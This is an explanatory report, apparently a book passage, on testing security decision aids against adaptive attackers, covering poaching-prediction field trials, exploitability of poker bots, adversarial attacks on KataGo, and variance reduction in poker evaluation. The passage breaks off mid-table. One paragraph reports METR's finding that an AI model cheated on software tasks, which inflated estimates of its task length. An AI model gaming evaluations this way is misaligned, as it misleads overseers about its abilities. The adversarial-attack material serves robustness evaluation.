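Wildlife parks offer a harder test, with real offenders. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes the three parts of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. The first predicts where poachers will strike, the second divides patrols among areas, and the third turns those assignments into routes that suit the terrain. The predictions come from years of ranger records and features such as rivers, roads and animal density.

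The earliest field tests took place in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, reports that rangers first spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as promising for poachers. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant and a cache of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of about 2 a month. Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing. The test had no comparison areas, so it could not show whether the model had identified unusually dangerous places or the rangers had searched harder.

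In an eight-month test that corrected this, rangers patrolled 27 areas of nine square kilometres each without knowing which 5 had high predicted risk and which 22 had low. They made 15 snare sightings in the high-risk areas and 4 in the low-risk ones, or 0.12 and 0.01 per kilometre walked. This large difference depends on very few areas. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any sightings, compared with three of the 22 low-risk areas, and the reported average and standard deviation imply that 12 of the 15 high-risk sightings came from one area. If we compare the number of areas with sightings instead of the number of sightings, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

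In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) ran the test in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, and added a medium-risk group. They chose places with little past patrolling so that the model could not succeed just by repeating the locations of past snare finds. Again, they did not tell the rangers which group each area was in.

| Trial | Predicted risk | One-kilometre cells patrolled | Cells with poaching | Finds per cell | Kilometres patrolled |
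|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 0.33 | 71.6 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 0.24 | 31.9 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 12.6 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 197.4 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 0.21 | 83.4 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 0.08 | 45.1 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 0.33 | 103.8 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 0.13 | 111.4 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 |

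In a second trial at Srepok in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and 2 of 25 medium-risk ones, and again found none in the low-risk areas.

The finds follow the predicted order every time, but uneven search effort makes the results from Murchison Falls harder to interpret. In the first trial there, rangers covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk cell and 1.3 in each low-risk one. More searching turns up more snares, so the extra effort may explain some of the difference in finds. Per kilometre, the low-risk cells in that trial yielded about twice as many finds as the high-risk ones. Xu and colleagues take the extra effort as a sign that the rangers' own judgement agreed with the model, which may be true but makes it harder to tell what the model added. Srepok is the cleaner test because effort per cell was nearly equal in its first trial.

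Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0105 for the two Murchison Falls trials together, and 0.023 and 0.007 for the trials at Srepok. Each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if predicted risk were unrelated to finds. A standard chi-squared test on the counts for the first Srepok trial gives about 0.0003, so the evidence there may be stronger than they claim. But all these tests treat cells as independent, although the cells lay in blocks. Srepok had only five blocks for each level of risk, and a single group of poachers could have set snares across several neighbouring cells.

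The version of the model later used at Srepok relied only on dry-season records. When the researchers trained it on three years of historical data and predicted the fourth, its AUCs were 0.77, 0.83 and 0.67 in successive years. Plain accuracy would have been useless because only 0.25% of those records showed any poaching. The drop in the last year shows that a model can rank places well for two years and noticeably worse in the next.

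### What the poaching tests left out

These trials tested the first part of PAWS, the predictions. At Srepok, rangers received the coordinates of blocks to visit, including blocks where the model predicted no poaching, and chose their own routes. Nobody compared patrols that followed the aid's plan with patrols that rangers planned themselves. The poachers also had only a few months to notice a change, so the trials provide little evidence of how long the predictions would stay accurate once patrols followed them.

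Rangers at Srepok removed over a thousand snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in an average month. The number of rangers there had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, so the increase is not clear evidence that the whole system works. For this reason, Xu and colleagues warn against comparing field results with historical averages.

They also claim that allowing for uncertainty in the forecasts increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. No ranger found those snares. The figure comes from a calculation in which the value of patrolling a cell is

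U = g − βgν,

where g is the predicted chance of finding poaching there, ν is the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The researchers computed one plan that maximises U and another that ignores uncertainty, then used U to compare them. The first plan was bound to do at least as well, because U is what it maximises.

Such a gain need not mean that patrols find more snares. Suppose a patrol can visit a cell where g is 0.5 and ν is 0.8, or one where g is 0.4 and ν is 0.2. With β at 1, the first cell has a value of 0.10 and the second 0.32. Choosing the second more than triples U, but the predicted chance of finding poaching falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The cautious choice may be sensible, since the forecast for the first cell could be badly wrong, but only a field trial of the two plans could show which finds more snares.

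### Inferring what an adversary wants

Records of past terrorist attacks are too sparse to train a model like the one in PAWS, and analysts often start from what the adversary seems to value. John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this approach on two animal rights groups that use civil disobedience. A research assistant studied each group's publications and websites without contacting anyone in the group, then built a utility function by listing the group's objectives, weighting them and scoring possible campaigns. The researchers separately questioned one representative of each group.

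For the first group, the two versions' utilities had a correlation of 0.81 across the four kinds of campaign they shared. For the second, the correlation was 0.58 across seven campaigns. Both versions ranked the same Antarctic whale campaign first but agreed little about the other six. With only four and seven campaigns, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, although John and Rosoff call this moderate to strong agreement. Agreement was also easier to reach in the second comparison because the representative used the assistant's list of objectives and scores and supplied only his own weights and attitudes to risk.

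The most useful finding is that both assistants underestimated how much the groups cared about media attention. The first representative gave it 41% of the total weight, while the assistant gave it 18%. John and Rosoff suggest that activists are unlikely to advertise this aim, so an analyst who reads only what they publish will tend to miss it. Such a mistake could greatly increase a defender's losses. In the patrol game, a small error about the extra effort of striking North raised the defender's loss from 2.04 to 4.90, and a defender could make the same error if the attacker privately valued the publicity of striking there.

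John and Rosoff acknowledge that one representative may not speak for a whole group, so a disagreement doesn't prove the assistant wrong. They also compared only stated preferences and didn't test whether either version would have predicted the groups' next campaigns.

### Using a forecast without relying on it

To avoid the problem, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, offer a robust method as an alternative to building ever better models of human attackers. Other methods keep the forecast but limit how much harm it can do, such as the restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007).

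1. Start with a forecast of how the opponent plays.
2. Imagine a modified game in which he must follow the forecast with probability w and can do whatever he likes the rest of the time.
3. Find the equilibrium of that game and use the defender's side of it.

The plan is the ordinary equilibrium plan when w is 0 and the best response to the forecast when w is 1. Values in between give a plan that exploits the forecast while limiting the losses if the opponent departs from it. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that such plans still profited from an opponent's suspected habits and were much harder to exploit than best responses to those habits.

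The patrol game shows how confident the defender has to be. With a forecast of 0.2, the defender minimises

w(2 + 1.2p) + (1 − w) × max(10(1 − p), 4p),

where p is the probability of guarding North. The answer stays at 5/7 until w reaches about 0.89, then jumps to "always South". The reason is that each step away from 5/7 gains little and risks a lot. Guarding North with probability 0.6 saves 0.14 per attack if the forecast is right and costs 1.14 if the attacker responds to the plan. A sharper forecast needs less trust. If the forecast is that he will certainly strike South, the switch comes at 0.71.

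A game this small has no useful compromise, whereas poker has so many decisions that a player can often exploit one habit without becoming much easier to exploit elsewhere. In both games, someone has to choose w, which is itself a forecast of how likely the original forecast is to hold. A defender who can't estimate that likelihood can instead set a limit on how exploitable their own strategy may be.

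### A test against opponents who can see the plan

Many of the laboratory players saw the plan's probabilities but had little chance to practise against it, and the real poachers did not see a plan. A test that could settle the disagreement would let opponents see a plan's probabilities and practise against it. Before each round, the forecaster would record a probability for every action the opponent might take under each of several plans, including the best guaranteed plan and the plan the forecasts recommend. The organisers would then draw one of these plans at random and show its probabilities to opponents paid to beat it. The opponents would see their results, discuss them and try again over many rounds.

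The organisers would score the recorded forecasts with a proper scoring rule, using the equilibrium forecast as the baseline, and compare the defender's actual losses under the different plans. If, after the opponents had time to study the recommended plan, the forecasts still beat the baseline and the plan still lost less than the guaranteed one, a defender could reasonably plan on the forecasts. If the advantage shrank from round to round, it came from the opponents' inexperience.

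Such a test needs a lot of attacks. If the true chance of a strike on North is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 beats the equilibrium forecast of 2/7 by an average of only 0.007 per attack on the Brier score. It takes about 350 independent attacks before the average lead is twice its standard error. Investigators of fare evasion or payment fraud could collect that many quickly, but airport police would need volunteers to play the attackers.

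## Does a good score in a model or a test hold against a new attacker?

Volunteers are expensive, so evaluators often use a program as the attacker. It can play thousands of rounds overnight, but the result depends on how good the program is. An aid may survive the test because it has no serious weakness or because the program failed to find one.

Any attack y that an evaluator tries gives only a lower bound on a plan's exploitability:

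exploitability(x) ≥ L(x, y) − v.

Suppose the evaluator tests "always South" against an attacker who picks a site by tossing a coin. This attacker does 5 damage on average, so the plan's exploitability is at least 5 − 2.86 = 2.14, though it is actually 7.14. If the attacker tries only South, he does no damage and the evaluator learns nothing. A heavy loss in a test therefore proves that a plan is weak, but a plan that loses little may still be highly exploitable.

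### Poker programs that won competitions

The exact calculation that Johanson and colleagues made for limit hold'em is infeasible in the no-limit game, where players can bet any number of their chips and there are over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers therefore judged no-limit programs by their matches against each other. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested several of these programs with a simple attacker called local best response.

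1. At the start of a hand, the attacker treats every pair of private cards its opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it looks up how often the opponent would have acted that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. On its own turn, it works out the average value of folding, calling and each bet it is considering, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards.
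4. It takes the most valuable action.

If the pot is P and the attacker has nothing to match, a bet of a is worth

f · P + (1 − f) · (w(P + a) − (1 − w)a),

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if he doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 and the attacker would win 40% of the time without betting, which is worth 4. A bet of 10 makes the opponent fold half the time, but he keeps his better hands, so w falls to 30%. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5, so the attacker bets.

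This attacker looks only one action ahead, but all its moves are legal, so on average it cannot win more than the best possible opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. The table shows these winnings, in milliblinds per hand, against two earlier competition programs and the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. For comparison, a program that folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand.

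| Program | Attacker may bet from the start | Attacker bets only in the last two rounds | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 3,302 |

Against the attacker, all four programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Their competition results did not show this weakness, since the top three programs of 2016 were less than 24 milliblinds a hand apart in their matches. Slumbot also beat Act1 in the competition, although the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

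The first two columns show how the test itself can mislead. The attacker is greedy and bets too much before it has enough information if it is allowed to bet from the start. An evaluator who ran only that version would have concluded that Hyperborean 2013 might be safer than folding every hand, and would have missed seven-eighths of the loss found by a version that waited to bet.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. An exact calculation put its exploitability at 90 against an opponent restricted to the same four actions. The simple attacker lost 536 a hand under that restriction, but won 2,403 a hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. The exploitability of 90 was correct for the four-action model, but real opponents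 can bet other amounts.

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead freeze the program under test and train a neural network, combined with search, to beat it. In two games small enough for an exact calculation, this learned attacker found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true exploitability. Against a poker strategy that acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and local best response found 65%. Against one that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%. Neither attacker is reliably stronger, so an evaluator should run both and report the larger loss.

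### Attack and repair in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, seemed hard to attack because it had learned by playing against itself, so every training game had an opponent trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

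The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search of possible future moves. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

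Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat the best humans. An evaluator who stopped before this test would have reported a complete repair. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, because it plays Go poorly apart from exploiting one serious flaw in KataGo.

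KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training, and the second attacker's win rate dropped steadily. After the attacker was trained further against the new versions, it won 47% of games at the same level of search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table shows how well each attacker did and their estimate of its computing as a share of the defender's.

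| Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing, 2022 | 96% | – | 10% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |
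| A different type of neural network | – | 78% | 467% |

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the latest defender and a defender to withstand the latest attacker. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, won 42% of games even when the defender searched deeply. The final defender had also become a worse player, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo with the same amount of search.

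The last row shows a test of the theory that the ring attack works because KataGo's type of network processes the board in small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 2.5% of games to the attacker from 2022, but 78% to a version of that attacker trained further against it, even though it searched much more deeply in the second test. The attacker's share of computing is high because the new program had received little training and the attacker had inherited most of its training from 2022. The extra training alone took less computing than training the defender did.

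This result is a reason for caution about a more recent design. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combine both types of network and report that the ring attack's success rate falls from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games that the 2022 attacker had already played. This is evidence that the new network judges those positions better, but a buyer can't tell from it how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

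The defences gave some protection. One new attacker, using 5% of the defender's computing, beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the defender examined 4,096. Defending against known attacks also took less computing than finding them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But the defenders did not learn how to stop ring attacks in general. To a human, the later ring attacks are minor variations on the first, and an amateur can stop them all by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

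Studies in other settings found similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in games with several parties, a defence gained through retraining collapsed once the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attacking and defending language models together made the defenders more robust in tests they had not trained on, though some attackers ended up using a narrow class of attack.

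### Attackers tuned to each defence

A learned attacker has settings, such as how fast it learns, that someone must choose before training it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested whether the same settings work against every defence. Their agents control simulated robots that run, hop or walk, and the attacker slightly falsifies what an agent observes. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with the same method, using 432 combinations of settings.

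For each defence, they listed the 5% of settings that did the most damage, about 22 of them. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 with 4 settings in common have a similarity of 4/40 = 0.1. The similarities were low, so settings that defeated one defence were often ineffective against another. If an evaluator tunes an attacker against one aid and reuses it on a second, the second will tend to look safer than it is.

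Their full test used three attack methods and 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 attackers they say is typical. The results for the walking robot show why several methods are needed. Each figure is the agent's reward, and the figures under attack are for the most damaging attacker of each type.

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
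| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Of the six defences, WocaR-RL scored highest without an attack and lowest under attack. An evaluator who used only SA-RL attackers would rank PA-ATLA far above Advis, but Advis scored higher when each faced its own worst attacker (2,155 to 1,624). This last difference is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

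Andam and colleagues, who developed Advis, chose the final version of each agent by how well it withstood the full set of attacks. The scores in the table therefore come from the same attacks used to choose those versions. Testing against attack methods introduced after that choice would have been stricter.

Summarizing thousands of results by their mean or median can hide catastrophic failures. When the researchers compared five agents across 432 attackers, the agent ranked first by both measures failed catastrophically against some attackers, while the agent that never did ranked lower. Suppose aid X scores 90 against 95 attackers and 0 against the other 5, while aid Y scores 80 against all 100. X has the higher mean, 85.5, but an opponent who can choose his method will use one of the five that X scores 0 against.

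The minimum reflects that choice, and is 0 for X and 80 for Y. CVaR, applied here to attackers instead of cases, averages the results against the most damaging share of them. Over the worst 10% of attackers, X scores 45 and Y scores 80. Andam and colleagues recommend a small share where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against ordinary attacks also matters. The size of the share can change which defence scores better. For the walking robot, Advis beat a defence called SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg did better over larger shares.

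Adding weak attackers to the list raises CVaR but not the minimum. If someone adds 100 attackers against which X scores 90, X's CVaR over the worst 5% rises from 0 to 45, even though the aid and the five dangerous attackers haven't changed. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of settings before the test and publish the minimum alongside CVaR.

### A protocol for testing with adaptive attackers

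These experiments suggest how to run such a test.

1. Let the attacker know the defence. The evaluator gives him a copy of the aid to practise on, unless there is good reason to think real opponents could never get one.
2. State the budget before starting, including computing, money, working hours and the number of attempts. Each aid gets the same budget and its own attackers, tuned against it by more than one method.
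3. Plot the results against effort, both the attacker's and the defender's.
4. After each repair, train a fresh attacker as well as retraining the old one, and repeat the whole test.
5. Measure performance without an attack each time, in case the repair has made the aid worse at its normal work.

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They differ in how much training an attacker needs to learn how to win. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the computing needed to train an attacker that wins a stated share of games. For a win rate of 50%, the computing needed has a natural ceiling. An attacker could use as much as the defender did, train an identical program and win half the games, so an attack is notable only if it takes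 less computing than that.

The plot should show the defender's effort because a single win rate can mislead. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues quote a 90% win rate for the attacker from the last of the nine rounds, but that attacker won 59% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move and 42% when it searched 65,536. A buyer needs the win rate for the amount of search the aid will use in practice.

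Testing against a fresh attacker matters because a retrained one tends to return to what worked before. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. It found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Another attacker started from the same version rediscovered a form of the ring attack, so a fresh start doesn't guarantee a new one.

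Evaluators also have to check how a tested system got its score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

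The main drawback of the protocol is the computing time it needs. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot. To reduce this, they tried sampling between 7 and 56 settings at random for one attack method. Larger samples found stronger attacks, but none as strong as the full search found. A small organisation may have to accept a weaker test, and should then report how much effort went into it.

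### Are real opponents weaker than test attackers?

Many users would object that few real opponents resemble these attackers. Local best response could look up what a poker program would do with every possible hand, which no player at the table can do. The Go attackers practised for thousands of processor-days against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas an organisation that kept losing in the same way would eventually notice. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before they did. Their attacker also won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs it had not practised on.

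These are good reasons to think the flaw was hard to find, but it was easy to use once found. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Other people repeated the attack against four more programs, including the two that the original attacker had rarely beaten. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a learned attack on agents in small poker games and other settings also worked on agents it had not trained against. However, that attacker could remove legal moves from its victim's choices, which few real opponents can do.

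An opponent therefore has to compare the cost of finding a weakness with the gain from using it repeatedly. Suppose it costs 100 to discover that the patrol always guards South, and each strike on North then does 7.14 more damage than the 5/7 plan would allow. If the attacker gains as much from that damage as the defender loses, he recovers the cost after about 14 strikes. A defender who would change the plan after two or three such losses has little to fear from him. But if fifty towns use the same aid and don't share reports of attacks, he can strike a different town each time. The reply is thus more convincing for an aid that one organisation uses, watches closely and can repair quickly than for a commercial product that anyone can buy and study.

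Relying on a good score also means assuming that the test attacker was strong. The version of local best response that bet too early won 619 from Hyperborean 2013, and any poker player who could win 1,000 would have been a stronger opponent.

To find out whether a good score holds for a particular kind of aid, evaluators could pay skilled people to attack it under realistic conditions. One group would have only an outsider's access, and another would also have a copy of the aid. A learned attacker would work on the same aid with a stated budget. The evaluators would record what each spent before its first success, then give one of the attacks to a third group and see how quickly its members could repeat it. If the outsiders found nothing after spending more than a successful attack would be worth, and the third group could not use the attack it was given, an organisation could reasonably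 rely on a test with a weaker attacker. If the outsiders found a weakness that the learned attacker had missed, the test with the learned attacker was too easy.

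## What can observed outcomes show about the quality of decisions?

Few organisations can pay skilled attackers for months, but any organisation that uses an aid soon has a record of outcomes. People who trust field results think this record should count for more than a model, because it reflects whatever the model leaves out. People who trust models reply that the record is noisy, incomplete and limited to plans somebody has used. They can cite the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of single decisions. A long record is better evidence than a single outcome, but an evaluator has to address several problems before relying on it.

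### How many attacks it takes

Suppose a defender wants to learn from results alone whether "always South" or the 5/7 plan is better against an attacker who strikes North 20% of the time, whatever the patrol does. "Always South" loses 10 in a fifth of attacks and nothing in the rest. Its mean loss is 2.0, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

0.2 × 10² − 2.0² = 16.

The 5/7 plan loses 10 in 5.7% of attacks and 4 in 57% of them. Its mean loss is 2.86 and its variance is 6.7.

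Evaluators commonly set two standards for a comparison like this. If the plans are equally good, the test should declare a difference only 5% of the time. If they differ as much as expected, it should detect the difference 80% of the time. The normal distribution turns these standards into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of attacks needed under each plan is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (16 + 6.7) / (2.86 − 2.0)² ≈ 240.

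That makes 480 attacks in all, or more than nine years at one a week, and the attacker would have to keep the same habits throughout. With thirty attacks under each plan, the worse plan would have the better results about one time in six. Halving the difference between the plans quadruples the number of attacks needed to detect it.

Poker results are also a noisy measure of skill. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

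### Subtracting luck

Evaluators can learn more from each attack or hand by removing the effect of luck whose odds they know. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this in poker, adjusting for the cards dealt, the program's own random choices, and the private cards it happened to hold.

For each card dealt and each random choice, the method adds a correction to the final result:

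correction = Σ p(a) · u(a) − u(o).

Here p(a) is the known probability of each card or action that could have come up, u(a) is a rough estimate of the hand's value afterwards, and o is the one that came up. Suppose the next card is equally likely to leave the program with a hand worth 6 or −2, an average of 2. If the good card comes, the correction is 2 − 6 = −4, and if the bad card comes, it is +4. A program that gets the good card and then wins 10 is credited with 10 − 4 = 6.

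These corrections average zero over many hands, so they do not favour either player. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but the corrections still average zero. If the good card were really worth only 3, for example, the corrections would still be −4 and +4 and would still cancel out.

The program's private cards require a different adjustment. The opponent cannot see them, so he would have acted the same way whichever cards the program held. The method therefore averages the result over all the hands the program could have had, weighting each hand by how likely the program would have been to play the same way with it.

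Burch and colleagues report that the method reduced the standard deviation of results by 85% in a match between a program and professionals. The number of games needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so reaching the same conclusion took one forty-fourth as many games. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that 33 professionals played 44,852 games in that match. The program won an average of 492 milliblinds a game before adjustment and 486 after it. The unadjusted average was just over 4 standard errors from zero, and the adjusted average was more than 20. The adjusted results were precise enough to draw conclusions about individual players.

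Crude estimates produce a smaller reduction in the number of hands needed. In an earlier version of their paper, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) used estimates that did not distinguish between most card situations. The standard deviation still fell from 26.0 chips to 8.1, enough to cut the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

In the patrol game, the method removes the variance caused by the defender's random draw but not the variance caused by the attacker's choices. When an attack falls on North under the 5/7 plan, the defender loses 10 or nothing depending on that day's draw. An evaluator who knows the plan can record the average loss, 2.86, instead. The average loss for an attack on South is also 2.86, so the plan's variance disappears. But "always South" involves no draw, so all its variance comes from the attacker's choices, and the evaluator can't average over those without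 knowing their probabilities. The comparison therefore still needs about 170 attacks under "always South".

### When the correction decides the result

An adjustment this powerful can change whether a program appears to have won or lost. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the six-player program Pluribus lost an average of 70 milliblinds a hand, with a standard error of 88. After adjustment, its developers reported a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Its reputation for beating the professionals therefore depends on the adjustment.

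Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, used the same hands to show how someone could abuse the method by tuning the value estimates after seeing the data. One set of estimates made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 milliblinds a hand, which is impossible because in poker one player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could make any player they chose appear to be either a winner or a loser, with overwhelming statistical significance in both cases.

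This is consistent with the proof that the corrections average zero, because the proof requires estimates that do not depend on how the recorded hands turned out. Kim and Sandholm therefore advise evaluators to fix the estimates before looking at the results. They stress that the published result for Pluribus was correct, and they know of no earlier study that broke this rule. The vendor of a security aid may supply both the estimates and the analysis, so an organisation would be wise to lodge the estimates with someone other than the vendor before the trial starts.

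Evaluators also need to know how at least one player chooses. Kim and Sandholm did not have access to Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. An established version of that correction reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85. A police force could supply the probabilities of its choices if it followed a computer's random draws, but not if its officers chose for themselves.

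The technique has made some tests affordable. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells poker training, used it in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* to score language models over 5,000 hands each against the company's own program. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that 5,000 adjusted hands on this benchmark are as informative as 150,000 unadjusted hands, which would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. Provost and colleagues claim a smaller reduction in the number of hands needed, about tenfold.

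The adjusted scores still come from play against one opponent, which plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt. Removing luck makes the scores more precise, but like the matches against Cepheus, they do not show how exploitable a player is. Provost and colleagues suspect that the language models are highly exploitable.

### Fewer attacks or fewer detections

A security agency usually hopes that its patrols will deter people, and deterred attacks leave no record. The agency knows how many people it catches, but that number is the product of how many try and how likely each is to be caught. Suppose 100 smugglers a month try to cross a border and officers catch 20. The next month they catch 10. That count alone doesn't show whether fewer smugglers tried or officers caught a smaller share. If officers still catch a fifth of those who try, attempts have fallen to 50, and 40 smugglers get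 through instead of 80. If 100 still try, officers are catching only a tenth of them, and 90 get through.

To tell these apart, the evaluator needs a measure of attempts that does not depend on the aid. The evaluator could inspect a random sample of travellers or vehicles, chosen regardless of the aid's advice, using the same effort and methods throughout the trial. If the share of offenders in the sample falls, fewer people are trying, but if it stays the same while captures fall, the patrols have got worse.

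Even a real fall in attempts may have nothing to do with the aid, because the season may have changed or another agency may have arrested a gang. To account for this, an evaluator can randomly assign places to the aid's schedule or the old one, so that nobody can give the aid the places where crime was about to fall anyway. Where only one schedule can run at a time, the evaluator can randomise which weeks or months use each schedule. The published accounts of the Los Angeles Metro trial do not mention this precaution.

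When periods with and without the aid alternate, deterrence can carry over from one to the next. A fare evader fined in a week with the aid may keep buying tickets for a month, which improves the results for the following weeks without the aid, so the comparison understates the aid's effect. Longer periods reduce this problem, as does leaving out the days just after each change.

Comparing places has the opposite problem if offenders move between them. Suppose ten stations with the aid and ten without it each have 100 fare evaders a day, and then 20 evaders a day move from each station with the aid to the stations without it. The evaluator finds an average of 80 evaders a day at stations with the aid and 120 at stations without it, and may report that the aid cut evasion by a third, even though the total is still 2,000 a day.

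Measuring displacement requires counting offences at the other places and times, and by the other methods, that offenders might have switched to. The evaluator can also assign the aid to whole railway lines instead of single stations, so that most offenders who move stay within the same group. Another design varies the share of stations on each line that get the aid. If untreated stations have more offences on lines where most other stations have the aid than on lines where few do, offenders have probably moved to those untreated stations.

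Using larger groups leaves fewer groups to compare. If two of four lines get the aid, there are only six possible assignments. Even if the aid had no effect, its two lines would be the best two one time in six by luck, so the trial could never meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, however many passengers officers checked.

The evaluator should measure total damage as well as the number of offences. In the patrol game, an attacker who learns that the patrol always guards North moves to South. North would then have no recorded attacks, which could look like perfect deterrence, but the defender would lose 4 per attack instead of the 2.86 guaranteed by the 5/7 plan. Displacement to a less valuable target can be a success. If the attacker moved to an empty shed and did only 1 unit of damage there, the defender would be better off with the same number of attacks.

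### Planting snares to find out what patrols miss

Even random inspections miss some offences. A wire snare on a forest floor is hard to see from a few metres away, and nobody knows how many the rangers walk past. Researchers can measure the share that patrols miss by hiding snares of their own and counting how many the patrols find.

In 2019, researchers did this in the fenced buffer zone of Olifants West Nature Reserve in South Africa, an area of about four square kilometres. Without telling the rangers, they set 166 imitation snares that could not trap an animal, made from wire that rangers had removed earlier. After 200 days, search teams had reported 39 of the snares, or 23%. The first report came after 77 days, and until then the patrol log had no record of any of them.

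The researchers also compared ways of searching. For each search, they used GPS tracks to count the snares within 10 metres of the route, then calculated what share the searchers had reported.

| Type of search | Share of nearby snares reported |
|---|---|
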